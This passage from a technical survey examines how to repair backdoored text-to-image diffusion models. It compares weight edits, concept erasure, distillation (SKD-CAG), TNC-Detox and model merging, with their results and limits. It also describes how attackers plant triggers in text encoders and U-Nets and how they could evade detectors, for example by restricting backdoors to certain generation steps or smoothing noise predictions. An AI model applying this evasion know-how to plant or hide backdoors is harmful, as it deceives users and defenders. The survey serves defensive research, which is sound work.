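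In the version that *Backdoor Sentinel* tested, "beautiful dog" produces a zebra. Mapping the phrase to an empty prompt doesn't restore the original output that the attack overwrote, so a user who asks for a beautiful dog on a beach gets an empty beach at best. UCE reduced the ASR of this attack almost to zero, but FID on triggered prompts, again measured against a clean model, only fell from 134 to 116, so the images still looked very different from a clean model's. (Wang, Gu and colleagues write that FID rose significantly, but their results table shows a decrease.)

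Mapping the trigger to something other than the empty prompt might work better. UCE can map a phrase to any other phrase, and Gandikota and colleagues mapped artists' names to "art". A defender could map "beautiful dog" to "dog", which kept its meaning because the attacker included it in a list of protected words. The prompt would lose some of the meaning of "beautiful" but still produce a dog. For "stop sign", the defender would need a synonym that the attack hadn't affected, or the correct output from a clean copy of the model. Neither T2IShield nor *Backdoor Sentinel* tested such a repair, since both used the empty prompt.

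A defender with a clean copy of the same model could also compare the weights and restore any that differ. This is simple if the suspect model is supposed to be an unmodified copy, but harder if it has been customised, because fine-tuning also changes weights. *REDEditing* (2025), a paper on another model-editing attack, recommends using watermarks that reveal tampering, as a temporary measure.

Neither edit suits a trigger defined by meaning, like the one in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A defender could edit many paraphrases of the trigger together, but could easily miss some, and Gandikota and colleagues' results suggest that editing several hundred would ruin the model.

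### Edits designed to limit side effects

Two methods from 2026 change how an edit affects other words. Novello and Tonello point out that UCE spreads tiny changes across entire matrices and works less well on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model with 340 million key and value weights instead of 19 million. Their method, SPACE, adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to UCE's loss. This penalty sets 80% to 90% of the weights to zero and makes larger changes to the rest. They tested SPACE on artistic styles, nudity and celebrities, but not on backdoors.

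On Stable Diffusion XL, the erasure was stronger, but the side effects didn't shrink. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh's style, the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts fell from 33.8 to 30.0, whereas UCE lowered it only to 33.6. The score for Picasso, which should have stayed the same, fell further, from 34.1 to 27.9, while UCE left it at 33.7. A backdoor repair using this method could therefore remove the backdoor more reliably but do more damage to how the model handles other words.

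Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, aim more directly at preserving other concepts. Their method, CARE, subtracts an unwanted direction from the cross-attention values while the model generates an image. Let $t$ be the value vector of the unwanted word, and let the rows of $B$ be the value vectors of $M$ words to keep. CARE subtracts along

$$d=\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

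The inverse reduces the parts of $t$ that it shares with the protected words, much as $C^{-1}$ does in ReFACT, and a smaller $\gamma$ protects those words more. In the two-dimensional example with $\gamma$ close to zero, the protected word does not move, and the similar unprotected word moves by 0.28, compared with 0.47 under plain UCE. The trigger goes to $(0.64,0.48)$ instead of zero because CARE leaves the part that the trigger shares with the protected word.

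Upman and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they erased the cartoon dog Snoopy, CARE changed images of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and ordinary dogs less than the method it builds on, and erased Snoopy slightly better. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE preserved other concepts better but erased Mickey less well. They tested cartoon characters, styles and celebrities, but no backdoors. CARE also changes no weights, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the original behaviour, and it isn't a repair in the sense used here. A defender might still be able to use the same direction in a permanent edit.

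### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has one text encoder, so ReFACT has only one place to edit. Stable Diffusion 3 has three: CLIP-L, CLIP-G and the much larger T5-XXL. *Tuning Just Enough* doesn't test any repairs, but its experiments help to show which encoders a repair must reach. They poison each encoder separately and then combine poisoned encoders with clean ones. Each combination therefore shows what would remain if a defender had perfectly restored the others:

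| What the backdoor changes | All three poisoned | Both CLIP encoders poisoned | Only CLIP-G poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 100% | – | 100% |
| Style | 100% | about 100% | – |
| An action | 76% | 76% | – |
| The whole prompt | 98% | 70% | – |

Restoring T5-XXL alone would do little, even though it contains most of the encoders' 5.6 billion parameters. Style and action backdoors would remain as effective as before, and a backdoor that overrides the whole prompt would still work 70% of the time. Restoring both T5-XXL and CLIP-L would have no effect on an object-replacement backdoor if CLIP-G stayed poisoned.

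Repairing CLIP-G alone may not be enough either. Some encoder combinations that include T5-XXL also worked well for overriding the whole prompt, and an earlier attack on FLUX, which has two text encoders, turned dogs into cats by changing only the T5 encoder. Since the defender doesn't know which encoders the attacker poisoned, repairing all of them is safest. If the model uses standard versions, replacing them with clean public copies would be simpler than editing them.

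ReFACT would probably need some redesign for T5-XXL. It finds the new value by comparing vectors at the end of the prompt, where CLIP's encoder gathers information from all the earlier tokens. T5's encoder lets tokens exchange information in both directions and wasn't trained to summarise the prompt at the end.

UCE is an alternative if the backdoor is in the image-generating network. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. But Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image tokens together and updates the text vectors from layer to layer, so after the first layer a trigger no longer has one fixed vector to put into the formula.

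A defender who intends to fine-tune a model should probably do so before editing it. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning can reverse ordinary UCE and ReFACT edits to Stable Diffusion and FLUX, though UCE's edits lasted better than ReFACT's.

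## Training away the effect of a known text trigger

A weight edit calculates new values for a few matrices. Fine-tuning can instead adjust the whole U-Net gradually, which may work better when a backdoor involves many layers or the trigger has several tokens. A defender who knows the trigger phrase can produce as many triggered training examples as needed by adding it to any prompt. The simplest option is to use a concept-erasure method with the trigger as the concept to erase.

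### Concept erasure by fine-tuning

Text-to-image models normally generate with guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise with the prompt and again without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference so that the image fits the prompt more closely. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reverse this for one concept. Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), trains the network to make the following prediction when the prompt is the concept's name, $c$:

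$$y=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ is a frozen copy of the original network, and $\eta$ sets how far the target moves away from the frozen copy's prediction for the concept. If the frozen copy predicts 0.3 at some pixel without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", the target for $\eta=1$ is 0.1. The method needs no image dataset, because the network being trained generates partly denoised images from the concept's name. A run takes 1,000 updates.

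ESD can train only the cross-attention layers, which works well for erasing artists' styles, or only the other layers, which works well for removing content even when the prompt doesn't name it. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten models, each to erase a different kind of object. A classifier recognised the erased object in 13% of images, down from 78%, but accuracy on the other nine kinds also fell, from 78% to 63%. Increasing $\eta$ strengthens the erasure but also does more damage to other content.

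The expression in square brackets represents what the model associates with the word. Gandikota and colleagues amplified it and decoded it into pictures, which showed recognisable styles and patterns. Pushing away from Van Gogh's style makes sense because no single picture is the correct replacement. For a trigger, the correct picture is the one that the same prompt gives without the trigger, but ESD doesn't aim for it. Suppose the network predicts 0.3 without a prompt and 0.7 with the trigger at a pixel in the attacker's patch. The ESD target is −0.1, so the model has to learn a new distortion instead of just ignoring the trigger.

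ESD also uses the concept's name as the whole prompt, whereas a trigger normally comes with a full caption. Correcting the response to the trigger alone may therefore not correct the trigger's effect in longer prompts. ESD has no loss that protects other prompts, which makes it prone to erasing too much, as Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Erased but Not Forgotten*.

A later version of ESD replaces the first term of the formula with the prediction for a chosen "anchor" concept. If the anchor were the clean prompt and $\eta$ were zero, the target would be the model's prediction for the clean prompt.

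### Using the model's clean output as the teacher

SKD-CAG (self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance) uses that target. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Sealing The Backdoor*. They assume that the defender has the weights and knows the trigger, but has neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the model.

Distillation means training one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. In SKD-CAG, both start as copies of the backdoored model. The teacher receives a prompt such as "a majestic castle on a hill", and the student receives the same prompt with the trigger in front. The student learns to predict the same noise as the teacher. The teacher should stay frozen, for the same reason as the reference network in Elijah.

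The prediction loss is the mean squared difference between the teacher's noise prediction $P_t$ and the student's, $P_s$, over width, height and channels:

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(P_t(i,j,k)-P_s(i,j,k)\big)^2$$

The attention loss does the same for the cross-attention maps of the prompt's $N$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{NWH}\sum_{n,i,j}\big(M^n_t(i,j)-M^n_s(i,j)\big)^2$$

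The total is $L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha L_{\text{attn}}$, with $\alpha=0.5$. Only the U-Net changes.

The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no attention map for it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- Gaussian noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the image.
- A black image, which reduces the trigger's attention to nothing.
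- The map of a random word, which they put into the clean prompt in the trigger's place.

SKD-CAG's prediction loss closely resembles the one that Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) use to plant a style backdoor in the BadT2I paper, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. Both methods give the student a triggered prompt. BadT2I's teacher is a clean model whose prompt ends in "black and white photo", while SKD-CAG's teacher is the suspect model with a plain prompt.

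### Results on pixel and style backdoors

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested SKD-CAG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two BadT2I backdoors. The pixel backdoor puts a patch in the top left corner of the image, and the style backdoor makes the image black and white. After each repair, people looked at the images from 100 triggered prompts and counted those without the patch or style. The table also gives CLIP-IQA (higher is better):

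| Method | Pixel removed | CLIP-IQA | Style removed | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.650 | – | 0.702 |
| Concept erasure (ESD) | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered captions | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
| Prediction loss only | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| SKD-CAG, Gaussian noise | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
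| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |

SKD-CAG removed every visible patch when the attention target was Gaussian noise, and 93% of the style effects when it was a black image. Most of this removal comes from the prediction loss. Adding attention matching with the best target repaired only three more images out of 100 in each test, which could easily be chance, and using random words as the target made the repair much worse. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report that attention matching also kept the images closer to the original model's. They support this with example pictures, since CLIP-IQA doesn't measure how close an image is to the right one.

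The third row pairs the original clean images with captions that contain the trigger. Zhai and colleagues had already found in 2023 that this removes a pixel backdoor quickly if the trigger is at the start of the caption, where the attacker had put it, and more slowly if it is at random positions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues consider the method impractical because defenders rarely have the original images. This objection seems weak, because a backdoored model can generate clean images itself.

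Concept erasure did badly on the patch, and training for longer didn't help:

| Passes over the data | Pixel removed | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 0.591 |
| 400 | 20% | 0.584 |
| 600 | 13% | 0.588 |

Image quality had already dropped after 200 passes and then hardly changed. The runs show no steady improvement, but they don't show that 600 passes are worse than 400, because the difference between 13% and 20% is small enough to be chance. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues observed that ESD blurred the whole picture rather than the patch specifically. They don't report which layers they trained, and ESD is sensitive to its settings. Braun and colleagues, for instance, had to raise its learning rate fivefold to erase celebrities effectively. Better tuning might have improved on 20%.

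ESD did better on the style backdoor, and the CLIP-IQA score didn't fall. This fits the explanation above, since black and white is a visual style like the ones ESD can erase by name, while a patch in one corner is not.

However, the table gives no result for the unrepaired model, so the style figures lack a baseline. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the black-and-white backdoor worked on only 76% of triggered prompts. If this one was similar, 24% of the images would have counted as "removed" before any repair, and ESD's 59% would overstate its effect. The missing baseline matters less for the patch, which appeared in up to 99% of Zhai and colleagues' triggered images.

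### Why style is harder, and why attention alone fails

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues attribute the weaker results on style to the fact that style spreads over the whole image. Zhai and colleagues' attention maps support this explanation. The trigger's attention concentrates on the patch in a model with a pixel backdoor, but covers the whole image in one with a style backdoor.

This may explain why the best attention target changed. Gaussian noise scatters the concentrated attention that a patch needs, but a style trigger's attention is already scattered, so the same target barely corrects it. A black image removes the attention in both cases. Random words probably fail because they leave the trigger with as much attention as an ordinary word, which is enough to keep affecting the image.

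Attention can't be the whole reason, since the prediction loss alone also did worse on style, 90% compared with 97%. A style backdoor connects the trigger to something the model could already draw, so the repair has to break that connection without damaging the model's ability to make black-and-white photographs. A repair for a patch backdoor doesn't have to preserve the model's ability to draw the attacker's patch.

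In a separate test of $\alpha$ on the patch, the repair removed 97% with $\alpha=0.3$, 100% with 0.5 and 90% with 0.7, but nothing with $\alpha=1$, which leaves only the attention loss. The test used 50 prompts, so a score of 97% is possible only if some prompts produced several images.

This loss compares attention maps, which record where each token acts, but ignores the value vectors, which determine what the token adds there. A trigger at the start of the prompt also alters the vectors of the words after it. The words "castle" and "hill" could therefore still produce the patch, even if the trigger's own attention fell to zero and those words' attention maps were matched.

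### When the clean prompt is a poor teacher

SKD-CAG relies on the trigger being irrelevant to the rest of the prompt. This is true of BadT2I's triggers, even when the target is an object. If the trigger plus "a dog" gives a cat, "a dog" alone still gives a dog, and the student can learn from it. (Neither this nor any other object backdoor was among the tests.)

With EvilEdit triggers such as "beautiful dog", removing the trigger from the teacher's prompt also removes the dog. Wang, Gu and colleagues raise this objection to unlearning methods in general in *Backdoor Sentinel*. A defender could leave "dog" in the teacher's prompt, but would first have to work out which part of the phrase is safe to keep.

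SKD-CAG can't remove a text-encoder backdoor that replaces the whole prompt, as in *Rickrolling the Artist*. Triggered prompts for a castle and a boat would reach the U-Net as identical vectors, so it couldn't learn to draw a different image for each. Training it to do so could also damage legitimate prompts that have the same vectors. The defender would need to apply the same idea to the encoder instead.

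### Spatial Attention Unlearning

The same five researchers also developed Spatial Attention Unlearning (SAU), which Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*. It looks for the part of the image that the trigger changed and replaces that part:

1. Generate images with and without the trigger, and record the U-Net's outputs (the latents) at every step.
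2. Average the triggered latents and the clean latents, and subtract one average from the other. The size of the difference at each location gives a map of the trigger's effect.
3. Compare the latents of a new triggered image with this map, using cosine similarity.
4. Make a primary mask, $m_p$, of the most similar areas, and a secondary mask, $m_s$, from a blurred version that includes their surroundings. Pass both through a sigmoid function to soften them.
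5. Blend the triggered latents $h_p$ with the clean latents $h_c$.
6. Blur the result slightly to hide the joins.

The blending formula, with $\alpha$ now the strength of the correction, is

$$h=h_p(1-m_p)(1-m_s)+\alpha\,m_p h_c+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,m_s h_c$$

Two details of this procedure look wrong. The masks contain only zeros and ones, so the sigmoid replaces those values with two others and leaves the edges as sharp as before. The blending weights also don't generally add up to one. Where both masks are close to 1, the clean latents have a total weight of $1.5\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would have to be about 2/3 to keep them at normal strength. An area that only the secondary mask covers would then get the clean latents at a third of their normal strength and almost none of the triggered ones.

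A more basic problem is that none of these steps changes the model's weights. The procedure corrects one image at a time, so it isn't a repair in the sense used here, despite its name. It also needs the clean latents, which come from running the prompt without the trigger, and that run already produces the clean image.

As in the SKD-CAG experiment, Jha and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the two types of BadT2I backdoor and 10,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. SAU removed the patch from all of the test images, which numbered more than 100. Its CLIP-IQA score was 0.702, compared with 0.650 for the backdoored model. For the style backdoor, they report partial mitigation but give no figure. A weaker result is to be expected there, because SAU replaces the affected region using the rest of the image, and a style trigger affects the whole image.

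### Knowing only half of the trigger

The trigger for SKD-CAG's pixel backdoor was the phrase "New Trigger". Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues repeated the repair as if they knew only one of the two words, and then tested it with the full phrase:

| Words used in the repair | Pixel removed | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| New Trigger | 100% | 0.689 |
| New | 99% | 0.705 |
| Trigger | 95% | 0.696 |

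The SKD-CAG paper concludes that the method remains very effective in practice with only part of the trigger. The result is encouraging but probably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger, their first version also produced the patch for prompts that contained only some of those words. If "New" alone activated the backdoor in the SKD-CAG test, the method was trained against a working trigger. Backdoors can also spread to similar phrases. *PEPPER* (2025), which proposes rewriting prompts as a defence, gives the example of a model that produces a zebra for both "beautiful cat" and "pretty neko".

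An attacker can prevent this. Zhai and colleagues added fragments of the trigger to half of the clean captions during training and inserted the whole trigger at the wrong position in the other half, so that only the complete phrase at the start of the prompt activated the backdoor. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes similar training to stop incomplete versions of its meaning-based trigger from activating the backdoor. On such a model, a fragment of the trigger would already give a clean image, so the student's and teacher's predictions would match from the start and the prediction loss would correct almost nothing.

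Training against half a phrase may also affect legitimate prompts. The repair teaches the model to ignore "New", so a request for "New York at night" might lose part of its meaning. CLIP-IQA would not detect this, because an image of the wrong city can have equally high visual quality.

### How realistic a known trigger is

A defender might find the trigger in an image service's prompt logs. According to *Tuning Just Enough*, users often copy prompts from untrusted sources, and tools that rewrite prompts can insert rare strings without the user noticing. Someone would still have to pick out any triggered prompts from the logs.

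Detecting triggered prompts is difficult for BadT2I, the attack that SKD-CAG repairs. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' 2026 tests, both versions of the T2IShield detector were right about half the time on this attack, no better than guessing. Their own detector reached 94% on a single-token trigger and 91% on a sentence trigger, while the earlier NaviT2I reached 91% and 75% on the same two tests. Braun and colleagues found that T2IShield could separate triggered from clean prompts fairly well for a different attack. After correctly flagging a prompt, the defender still has to work out which of its words are the trigger.

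Defenders are more likely to notice the target than the trigger, because users may complain about an unwanted image. They could then erase the target by name, but the trigger may keep working. Braun and colleagues planted triggers for ten celebrities by training every layer of the U-Net, then used ESD to erase each celebrity. On average, the celebrity's name then produced a recognisable likeness in only 2% of images, but the trigger still did so in 55%. For everyday objects, the trigger worked 71% of the time after ESD. Receler, an erasure method that searches for other ways to produce the concept, reduced the trigger's success rate for celebrities from 55% to 19%. But accuracy on other celebrities was only 67%, compared with 92% for the original model. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) warns that researchers have paid little attention to whether erased concepts stay erased after further fine-tuning.

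Finding one trigger also doesn't rule out others. Zhai and colleagues planted a pixel, an object and a style backdoor in one model, each with its own trigger. The backdoors worked 98%, 62% and 73% of the time, respectively, about as well as backdoors planted separately. SKD-CAG's losses don't direct the repair at triggers the defender hasn't found.

A company that knows the trigger can take the simpler step of deleting it from every prompt before generation. This does not reduce image quality if the trigger is a meaningless string. Filtering is much cruder when the trigger is unknown. Zhai and colleagues tried ONION, a filter that removes words that look out of place. At its strictest setting, the patch still appeared 18% of the time, and FID rose from 13.0 to 18.9. Repairing the weights is therefore most useful when other people will download the model and run it without the company's filter.

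## Repair without knowing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still fine-tune the model on clean images to try to remove the backdoor. Many users do this unintentionally when they adapt a downloaded model to their own data. Clean fine-tuning takes little compute, but it seldom removes a backdoor on its own. Other methods start from a prompt that a detector has flagged, or mix the suspect model with a clean one.

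### Why clean fine-tuning usually fails

An and colleagues fine-tuned three BadDiffusion models, each with a different trigger-target pair, on 10% of the clean training data. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to 100% throughout.

Text triggers can survive fine-tuning on clean data just as well. Zhai and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,000 training steps, then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps on ordinary captioned images from the same collection. The corner of a triggered image still closely matched the attacker's patch, with an MSE of 0.068. The 2026 paper *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports a similar result for SemBD, whose trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a clean dataset left ASR above 90%, whether it updated all the weights or used LoRA.

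A model with only two weights shows why. Suppose that its output is $w_1x+w_2s$, where $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and that the attacker has chosen $w_2$. If the correct output is $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w_2$ is

$$-2s\,(y-w_1x-w_2s)$$

On clean data $s$ is always 0, so the gradient is 0 too, and $w_2$ keeps the attacker's value however long the training lasts.

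Training on clean data can disturb a backdoor by accident, because the trigger relies on weights that the model also uses for normal generation. But the attacker also trained the model to do well on clean inputs, so there is little error to correct and the weights change little. Unfamiliar data will change them more, but not in a direction that specifically opposes the backdoor.

Zhai and colleagues added the trigger to clean captions in some runs, and the results support this explanation. The model could learn from those captions what a triggered prompt should produce, which it can't learn from ordinary captions, and the backdoor soon disappeared.

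*Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes an attack that plants backdoors for several concepts in one model, and reports that later fine-tuning weakened them gradually but did not erase them at once. LoRA weakened them less than full fine-tuning did, as one would expect if the damage depends on how far the weights move. A user who has fine-tuned a downloaded model therefore can't assume that a backdoor is gone, or that it still works as well as before.

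### Finding the steps where the backdoor acts

TNC-Detox, the repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel*, supplies the missing gradient without working out which words are the trigger. Wang, Gu and colleagues pair it with a detector, TNC-Detect, which flags suspicious prompts as the model runs. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. On an ordinary prompt, the network's noise predictions change smoothly from one step to the next, whereas a trigger can cause a sudden jump. The detector measures the change at each step $t$ for a prompt $c$:

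$$\text{TNC}_t(c)=\text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

It compares this value with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for 500 clean prompts, and flags the prompt if any monitored step exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$. The multiplier $k_t$ varies between 2.5 and 6:

$$k_t=2.5+3.5\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

The multiplier is low early in generation, when clean prompts vary most, and the detector is more sensitive. The multiplier rises later because the predictions stabilize and even a small fluctuation could exceed a low threshold.

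The detector monitors only the first 60% of the generation steps, so an attacker might try to evade it by confining the backdoor to the rest. When Wang, Gu and colleagues trained BadT2I backdoors only on the last 40% of steps, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero, compared with 100% when they trained only on the first 60%. They explain that the content of the image is already settled by the late steps, which refine details.

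The repair window runs from the start of generation to the last step that exceeded its threshold. In the experiments, it covered the first 20% of generation for the BadT2I backdoors and the first 60% for EvilEdit and a backdoor planted by personalised fine-tuning. The detector monitors only that first 60%, so the repair was not very narrowly targeted for the latter two attacks.

### The two repair losses

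The repair runs as follows:

1. Take one flagged prompt and have a language model write 100 longer versions. Each must contain the original prompt word for word, with new details only before or after it.
2. Have a clean reference model draw an image for each version, and have the suspect model do the same.
3. Pick a step $t$ from the repair window and add the same noise $\epsilon$ to both images, giving $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{poison},t}$.
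4. Run the suspect model on both noised images with the flagged prompt, compute the losses below, and update its weights.

The first loss is the ordinary diffusion loss on the reference image:

$$L_{\text{ref}}=\big\lVert\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c_p)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2$$

Here $c_p$ is the prompt with the trigger still in it. The loss trains the model to produce the correct picture from a triggered prompt, much as Zhai and colleagues did by putting the trigger into clean captions.

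Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the suspect model's noise prediction for the reference image and $p_{\text{own}}$ its prediction for the image it drew itself. The second loss is the cosine similarity between them:

$$L_{\text{decouple}}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}\cdot p_{\text{own}}}{\lVert p_{\text{ref}}\rVert\,\lVert p_{\text{own}}\rVert}$$

Both images contain the same noise, so a model that denoised both correctly would make the same prediction for each, and the cosine would be 1. Lowering the cosine forces at least one prediction to be wrong. Since $L_{\text{ref}}$ keeps the first prediction close to the true noise, the second has to move away from it. The model becomes worse at denoising a picture that already shows the attacker's target, so it can't easily complete that picture.

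The total loss is $L_{\text{ref}}+0.1\,L_{\text{decouple}}$. Wang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that $L_{\text{decouple}}$ disrupts the backdoor without restoring the right image, and may harm image quality. The two losses also partly conflict. In the first fifth of generation, Stable Diffusion's schedule gives the image a weight of only about 7% to 19%, so the two inputs are nearly identical, but the model has to treat them differently.

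The repair takes 50 updates with two examples each, or about three minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

### Results against other repairs

The "five representative backdoor attacks" in the paper's abstract apply only to detection. The repair tests leave out VillanDiffusion and cover the other four attacks. The main ones use Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compare TNC-Detox with the weight edits ReFACT and UCE, and with two reduced versions of itself. One drops the decoupling loss, and the other trains on all steps instead of the repair window. The table shows ASR:

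| Method | BadT2I, invisible character | BadT2I, "I like this photo." | EvilEdit, "beautiful dog" | Personalised, "<dog-toy>" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 100% | 47% | 93% | 84.9% |
| ReFACT | 0.5% | 75% | 37% | 82% | 48.5% |
| UCE | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 91% | 23.2% |
| No decoupling loss | 44% | 54% | 19% | 40% | 39.2% |
| All steps | 43% | 42% | 10% | 24% | 29.7% |
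| TNC-Detox | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 1.5% |

The paper's main reported result is that the repair invalidates 98.5% of triggered samples, leaving 1.5% on which the attacks still work. The 98.5% includes some samples on which the attacks would have failed anyway, since EvilEdit worked less than half the time before repair. Relative to the average success rate of 84.9% before repair, the reduction is 98.2%, which is only slightly lower.

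Image quality is less clear-cut. In the next table, each cell gives FID on clean prompts and then on triggered prompts, measured against images from a clean model:

| Method | Invisible character | "I like this photo." | "beautiful dog" | "<dog-toy>" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 39.3 / 54.4 | 41.2 / 56.3 | 36.3 / 134.5 | 54.8 / 179.1 | 42.9 / 106.1 |
| ReFACT | 39.4 / 53.1 | 41.2 / 49.5 | 36.8 / 148.3 | 54.8 / 141.1 | 43.0 / 98.0 |
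| UCE | 128.5 / 75.2 | 46.7 / 48.6 | 112.4 / 116.1 | 73.3 / 159.2 | 90.2 / 99.8 |
| No decoupling loss | 44.2 / 52.2 | 43.8 / 55.0 | 40.7 / 94.0 | 39.4 / 61.3 | 42.0 / 65.6 |
| All steps | 43.2 / 51.7 | 44.7 / 56.7 | 48.1 / 76.5 | 37.9 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 57.7 |
| TNC-Detox | 43.5 / 46.3 | 46.6 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 60.1 | 35.1 / 36.0 | 42.4 / 48.0 |

TNC-Detox raised FID on clean images, where lower is better, by 11%, 13% and 22% for three of the four models. It seems harmless on average only because FID improved greatly for the fourth, personalised model. That improvement may not benefit the model's owner. The repair trains the suspect model on pictures from clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, and resembling a clean model lowers FID. If personalised fine-tuning had taught the model something useful, forgetting it could also lower FID.

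TNC-Detox's advantage over weight editing depends on the trigger. ReFACT removed the single-character backdoor almost as completely as TNC-Detox and did less damage to clean images, while UCE matched TNC-Detox on "I like this photo." TNC-Detox did much better on the other two triggers. For "beautiful dog", it lowered FID on triggered prompts from 134 to 60, while UCE lowered it to 116. The reference pictures contain dogs, so the model can relearn the phrase instead of ignoring it.

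A separate test used a vision-language model to measure how often images from the model with the invisible-character trigger showed the requested artistic style. The rate fell from 94% to 91% for Van Gogh, from 82% to 80% for Picasso and from 64% to 61% for ukiyo-e prints. These losses are small, but the test covers only one attack.

### What the window and the second loss contribute

Training on all steps can also remove a backdoor, but it takes longer. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the "I like this photo." backdoor:

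| Steps trained | Updates | ASR | FID, clean prompts | FID, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 41.8% | 44.7 | 56.7 |
| All | 100 | 5.2% | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| All | 200 | 0.3% | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| First 20% | 50 | 0% | 46.6 | 49.6 |

Much of the difference probably comes from which generation steps the updates target. If training samples all steps evenly, about 40 of 200 updates fall in the first fifth of generation, close to the 50 that the windowed repair makes there. The other 160 do little against the backdoor and cause extra damage to clean images. In another test, widening the window similarly worsened both image quality and ASR.

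The evidence that the decoupling loss is necessary is weaker. Without it, average ASR was still 39% after 50 updates, but training may have stopped too early. In the SKD-CAG experiments, longer training on correct pictures with triggered captions removed 97% of the patches. The decoupling loss clearly speeds up the repair, but a longer run without it would show whether it does more than that.

The number of rewritten prompts mattered less. ASR was zero with anywhere from 10 to 200 of them. FID on triggered prompts improved as the number grew, but the gains were small near 200.

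### What the defender still has to supply

Wang, Gu and colleagues call their repair "trigger-agnostic", and nobody has to identify the trigger words, but the repair does need a flagged prompt that contains them. The instructions to the language model ensure that all 100 versions of that prompt keep the trigger. A defender who has only the diffusion model's weights therefore can't start the repair. The method also doesn't directly train the model against a second trigger that no flagged prompt contains.

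Finding the first example depends on the detector. It did well on the two BadT2I backdoors, but its accuracy was only 74% on EvilEdit and 75% on the personalised model, where guessing would give 50%. A false alarm could do some harm, because both models would generate correct images and the decoupling loss would push the suspect model away from a correct one, so someone should compare the two models' images before starting the repair. An attacker can also lower the detection rate by training the model to keep successive noise predictions similar, although this noticeably degraded the model's images in the paper's test.

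The repair also needs a correct picture for a triggered prompt, which the reference model supplies. This model may be a black box and may contain other backdoors. Wang, Gu and colleagues require only that it behave normally on the flagged prompt, which a person can check from a few samples.

In the main tests, though, the reference was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the suspect models were backdoored versions of it. A defender who has the clean copy could often just use it instead. The repair is more useful when the suspect model can do something the reference can't, but then the reference may generate the wrong image. For example, if a flagged prompt names a company's own product, an outside model won't have been trained on images of it.

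The tests on Stable Diffusion XL are closer to a realistic case, because the reference was still the smaller 1.4 model. ASR fell from 100% to zero for both BadT2I backdoors, from 65% to 5.5% for EvilEdit and from 99% to 2.5% for the personalised model. FID on clean prompts rose by between 0.1% and 11%. If that FID again compares the images with the 1.4 model's, it wouldn't show whether the larger model lost quality by learning from the smaller one.

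### Averaging with a clean model

Two models that descend from the same original can often be merged by averaging their weights. If $\theta_0$ is the original, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes that later training made to each copy, the average is

$$\theta=\theta_0+\tfrac12\Delta_1+\tfrac12\Delta_2$$

Merging a clean copy of a model with a backdoored one keeps only half of the attacker's change, which may be too little for the backdoor to work. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models without text prompts. The attacks included UIBDiffusion, which uses a trigger people can't see, and BadMerging, which an attacker optimises to survive merging.

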